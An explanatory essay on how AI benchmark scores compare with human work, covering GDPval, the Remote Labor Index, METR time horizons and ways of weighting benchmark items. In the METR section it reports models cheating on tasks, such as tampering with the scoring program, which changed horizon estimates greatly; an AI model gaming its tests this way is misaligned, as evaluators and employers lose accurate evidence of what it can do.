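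James Fodor argues in *Line Goes Up?* (2025) that rising benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability, partly because developers optimize for the benchmarks. He also cites experiments with altered questions, where models fail in ways their scores wouldn't suggest.

These arguments show that a high score doesn't prove that a model has a general ability, but not that the model lacks it. The best response is to remove one suspected fault from the test and see whether models still lead. Leading models now match or beat the human averages on ARC-AGI-2, whose main puzzles are private, and on Humanity's First Exam, which varies the wording and layout of its questions. In BrainBench and the persuasion study, models also beat experts on tasks that aren't ordinary exams.

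This answers Mitchell's first three reasons better than her fourth, because even a better test can't show whether scores carry over to real work. Checking that requires comparisons with what professionals produce. The answer also doesn't make the headline accurate for 2024, when leading models scored less than half as much as people on SimpleBench's everyday questions.

In late 2026, the headline is much closer to the truth for short text tasks, but it is still overstated for tasks that depend on reading a picture accurately.

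### When "exceeds human level" is a definite claim

"Human level" can refer to at least three quantities. Let $h_i(x)$ be the chance that person $i$ gets task $x$ right, with $E$ again the average over the task distribution. Then

$$\text{average over } i \text{ of } E[h_i] \;\le\; \max_i E[h_i] \;\le\; E\left[\max_i h_i\right]$$

A human score can mean the average person's score, the best person's score, or the score of a committee that gives each task to whichever member is best at it. An invented test, half botany and half history, shows how far apart these scores can be.

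| | Botany | History | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Historian | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Model | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The average person scores 50%, the best person 55% and the committee 85%. The model outscores both people on the whole test, but each would beat it in their own subject. The model is the better choice for someone who wants a single assistant for both subjects, but not for someone who can hire both specialists.

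A claim that a model exceeds human level therefore has to specify which of these it means, which people and tasks it covers, and how the tasks are weighted. It also has to give the test conditions, including practice, time, tools and a reason to try hard for the people, and the harness, number of attempts and amount of computation for the model. The lead has to be larger than the combined uncertainty of the two scores could easily explain. If the standard error is 2 points for the model's score and 3 for the people's, the standard error of the lead is $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2}$, or about 3.6 points, so a lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

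In the token experiment, GPT-3's first guess at the next token in random passages from OpenWebText was right 56% of the time, while 60 paid players, most of whom had practised for less than five hours, averaged 29%. This supports a claim about that model, task, text and group of players. The broader claim that "language models are better than people at language" leaves out these details, which readers would need to check it.

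## Scores on samples of paid work

Mitchell's last reason for caution was that a benchmark score may not predict how well a system does real work, which researchers can check by testing models on such work. Paid work also offers a defensible way to weight tasks, because an employer or client has already decided that each one was worth its cost. A test based on paid work leaves out unpaid tasks, such as a pupil's homework, but its basis is more principled than choosing questions because they were free to download.

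Nobody has a complete list of paid tasks, so the builders of these tests had to construct their samples. Some asked professionals to write tasks like those they do at work, and others bought finished projects from freelancers.

### The same assignment for a professional and a model

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's sample of paid work from economic statistics. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

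In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The occupations were chosen based on wages, but each has the same number of tasks, so a simple average counts a small occupation as much as a large one.

Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with the task writer's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. On a subset of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, and graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's.

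*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. It won 60% of the comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so with 14% ties it would score 57%. The result is therefore direct evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead of the professionals on these tasks. They are a demanding comparison group, because each task has its own specialist.

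A win rate doesn't translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed when a professional tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time to review its work, $w$ is the chance that its work is better than the professional's, and $H$ is the time the professional needs alone. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person and did better work 39% of the time, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, which did better work 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished sooner working alone.

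The formula understates the model's usefulness in one way. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's, so a busy employer might have used it. But they also rated about 3% of these losses catastrophic, and the formula doesn't count the harm from insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

### Would a client accept the project?

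The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses jobs that people have already done. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected most of them from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, paying an average of $41 for each old project. The final 240 projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633 to complete. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Another was to arrange *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments.

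Each project comes with the brief, any files the freelancer needed and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects.

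The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. The team rechecked the accepted work, so false acceptances should be rare, but this check could not find good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The table uses figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, with the percentages converted into numbers of projects.

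| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but the difference is trivial because chance could move the score by about five points either way. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably score higher.

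Some of the rise from 2.5% since launch is due to more time and better tools rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that in the first tests, models had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The three newest models in the table had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work before submission. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The newer setup is a fairer test of what models can do.

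The new results also show why the organizers still pay people to judge the work. They built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its average score was about right. But it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models are still poor at operating that kind of software. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, however, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

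The 15.8% automation rate has no measured human score to compare it with. The freelancer's work is the standard, so it passes by definition, and nobody has given a second freelancer the same brief. Some of those attempts would surely fail too, so the human score would be below 100%. As in Humanity's Last Exam, the human standard also comes from many specialists, each working in their own field. The rate is therefore good evidence of how often a client could replace the specialist with a model, but weak evidence of how a model compares with a single person across all 240 projects.

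### Why the launch results were so far apart

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 and evaluated some of the same models. GPT-5 produced better work than the professional on 39% of GDPval's tasks but completed 1.7% (four of 240) of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | written by professionals from their experience | mostly finished freelance projects |
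| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical product | text, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Question for the judges | Which is better, or are they equal? | Would a client accept it? |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give models a fixed brief, so the brief can't explain much of the gap. It probably makes models look more useful than they are on both tests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Office workers often have to find out what their manager wants. A fixed brief is closer to normal practice for freelancers, but their clients usually ask for changes before accepting the work. Models in the Remote Labor Index get no such feedback.

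Longer projects may not have been harder for models simply because of their length, although that is a more obvious explanation. On GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take people less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that the newer models' success rates didn't fall as the time a person needed increased. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

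The type of product seems to matter more. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the models' few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts. Their failures included eight-second videos where the client wanted eight minutes, and houses that changed shape from one view to the next. A model that can't watch its own video properly has little chance of correcting it, and the short time limit and missing software presumably made correction harder.

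The effect of the standard of acceptance is harder to assess, because neither test is stricter in every respect. A usable report that is slightly worse than the professional's loses on GDPval, though a client might accept it. On the other test, an otherwise excellent project can fail because of one missing file. At launch, evaluators found 35.7% of the models' projects incomplete and 17.6% affected by corrupted or unusable files. Such work would have done badly on GDPval too, so the standard probably explains less of the gap than the type of work and the equipment.

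### Tasks measured in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones the model completes. The model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Employers already measure work in human time, but METR's tasks aren't a sample of paid work in general.

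To find the horizon, METR fits a falling curve to the results. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $k = 1$ and the horizon is one hour. The model then completes half of the one-hour tasks and a third of the two-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. A long 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone could safely leave the model alone with a task of that length.

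In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and said that none of them was robust. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing it as intended, for example by tampering with the scoring program.

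The curve shows why the choice can change the estimate so much. Suppose again that $k = 1$ and that the longest tasks take 16 hours. If a model passes 40% of them, its estimated horizon is about 11 hours. If counting its cheating as success raises the pass rate to 95%, the estimate is about 300 hours, even though no task it was tested on takes longer than 16. (These pass rates are invented.) Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly.

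To study how far its tasks differ from ordinary work, METR also rated them for messy features when it introduced the measure in 2025, such as whether the situation changes during the task or a mistake can't be undone. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. Most of METR's tasks were fairly tidy, so a model's horizon on everyday work is probably shorter than its published one.

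Automatic scoring adds to the problem because tests can pass code that maintainers would reject and fail code that is correct. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready for the maintainers to add to the project. Common faults included poor documentation and too few new tests. In a later METR study, maintainers said they would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that some of its tests reject correct fixes.

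The horizon measures a model's ability by the time tasks take people, and doesn't show how far the model is ahead of them. It also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on, so a model with a 16-hour horizon on software can still fail a short job in music. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index and found that it fitted poorly, because longer projects weren't harder for the models.

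### Choosing the weights

Even with a good sample of tasks, the score depends on how much each item counts, and most benchmarks count every item equally. Different weights can put a different model first, for example when the subjects in Humanity's Last Exam are reweighted. They also change which abilities developers have reason to improve if they want the top score.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, tried weighting benchmark items by what workers want from AI. The items came from a collection that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. In an earlier survey, 1,500 workers had rated how much they wanted AI to automate various work tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. The team grouped these tasks into 24 broad activities, such as scheduling work or interpreting information for others. A language model then picked the five activities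 each item drew on most, and the item's weight depended on what workers wanted for those activities.

Only 6% of the weight for automation fell on activities where workers wanted AI to do the work or help a person do it. Over a quarter fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI involvement. Mathematics items fit the workers' preferences particularly badly, and for each of the 52, at least one general-knowledge item fit them better. A score with these weights would therefore give developers less reason to work on mathematics than an ordinary average does.

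Mathematics questions can still be useful. Scientists, students and consumers had no say in these weights, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge. The method also rates an item by its content, but an item can be valuable for what it predicts. If models that do well on mathematics also tend to write better reports, as the correlations between benchmarks suggest they might, a mathematics question could help predict how well a model writes reports, even if no worker wants AI to do algebra.

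The paper also shows that the best weights for steering developers differ from the best ones for measuring usefulness. In its simplest case, with one item and one way to improve on it, the ideal weight is

$$v = w \cdot \frac{x}{x + rs}$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how easily a developer can improve on it, $s$ is how much scores vary by chance, and $r$ is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. A valuable item should count for less if its scores are very noisy, because a developer may not invest in an improvement that might not show up. Someone who only wants to know how useful today's models are has no such reason to reduce its weight. To estimate noise and ease of improvement, the team had to use small models with 410 million and 4 billion parameters, so its results on those two points may not apply to leading models.

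The research firm SemiAnalysis weights tasks by where it expects AI companies to earn money. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to base a benchmark on shares of GDP or on a list of occupations. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%.

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, identifies that model as Claude Opus 5.5 and lists GPT-6 Astra third at 9.6%. Astra ranks first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. SemiAnalysis attributes this to safety filters, which lowered both models' scores in those fields. The lower score is accurate for a customer whose requests the filters block, but it understates what Astra can do in biology.

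### Work that someone can specify and grade

All of these samples are selective, because a task can enter a test only if someone can write it down and judge the result. GDPval leaves out manual work, work that depends on private data or company software, and anything that requires talking to other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories before they collected any projects. They dropped tutoring because it needs a client, search-engine optimization because the results take time to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser.

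In the selection formula, these tasks have no chance of being included, but it isn't clear which way that biases the score. Leaving out back-end programming probably lowers models' scores on the Remote Labor Index, since models are good at code. Leaving out tutoring and project management may raise or lower the scores. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but mainly for isolated tasks that someone delegates. They compare this to the effect of coding agents on programmers, who now spend more time planning and checking.

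These scores are also a poor guide to a model's knowledge or general reasoning ability. OpenAI found stray black squares in over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced. A longer prompt that told the model to check its files eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by about five points. The prompt made GPT-5's work more useful without adding to its knowledge of accounting or nursing. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and models are allowed to search the web, so they can succeed without already having the relevant knowledge. About 5% of the tasks, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, are set at a time that has now passed, so a newer model can look up what happened.

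Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing models on their own work, as Riemer and Peter recommend. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks modelled on its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate Epoch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a test of six models on real Epoch tasks, and again none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer judging by its own standards, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, so even the highest combined scores available didn't mean that a model could do the jobs of Epoch's staff.
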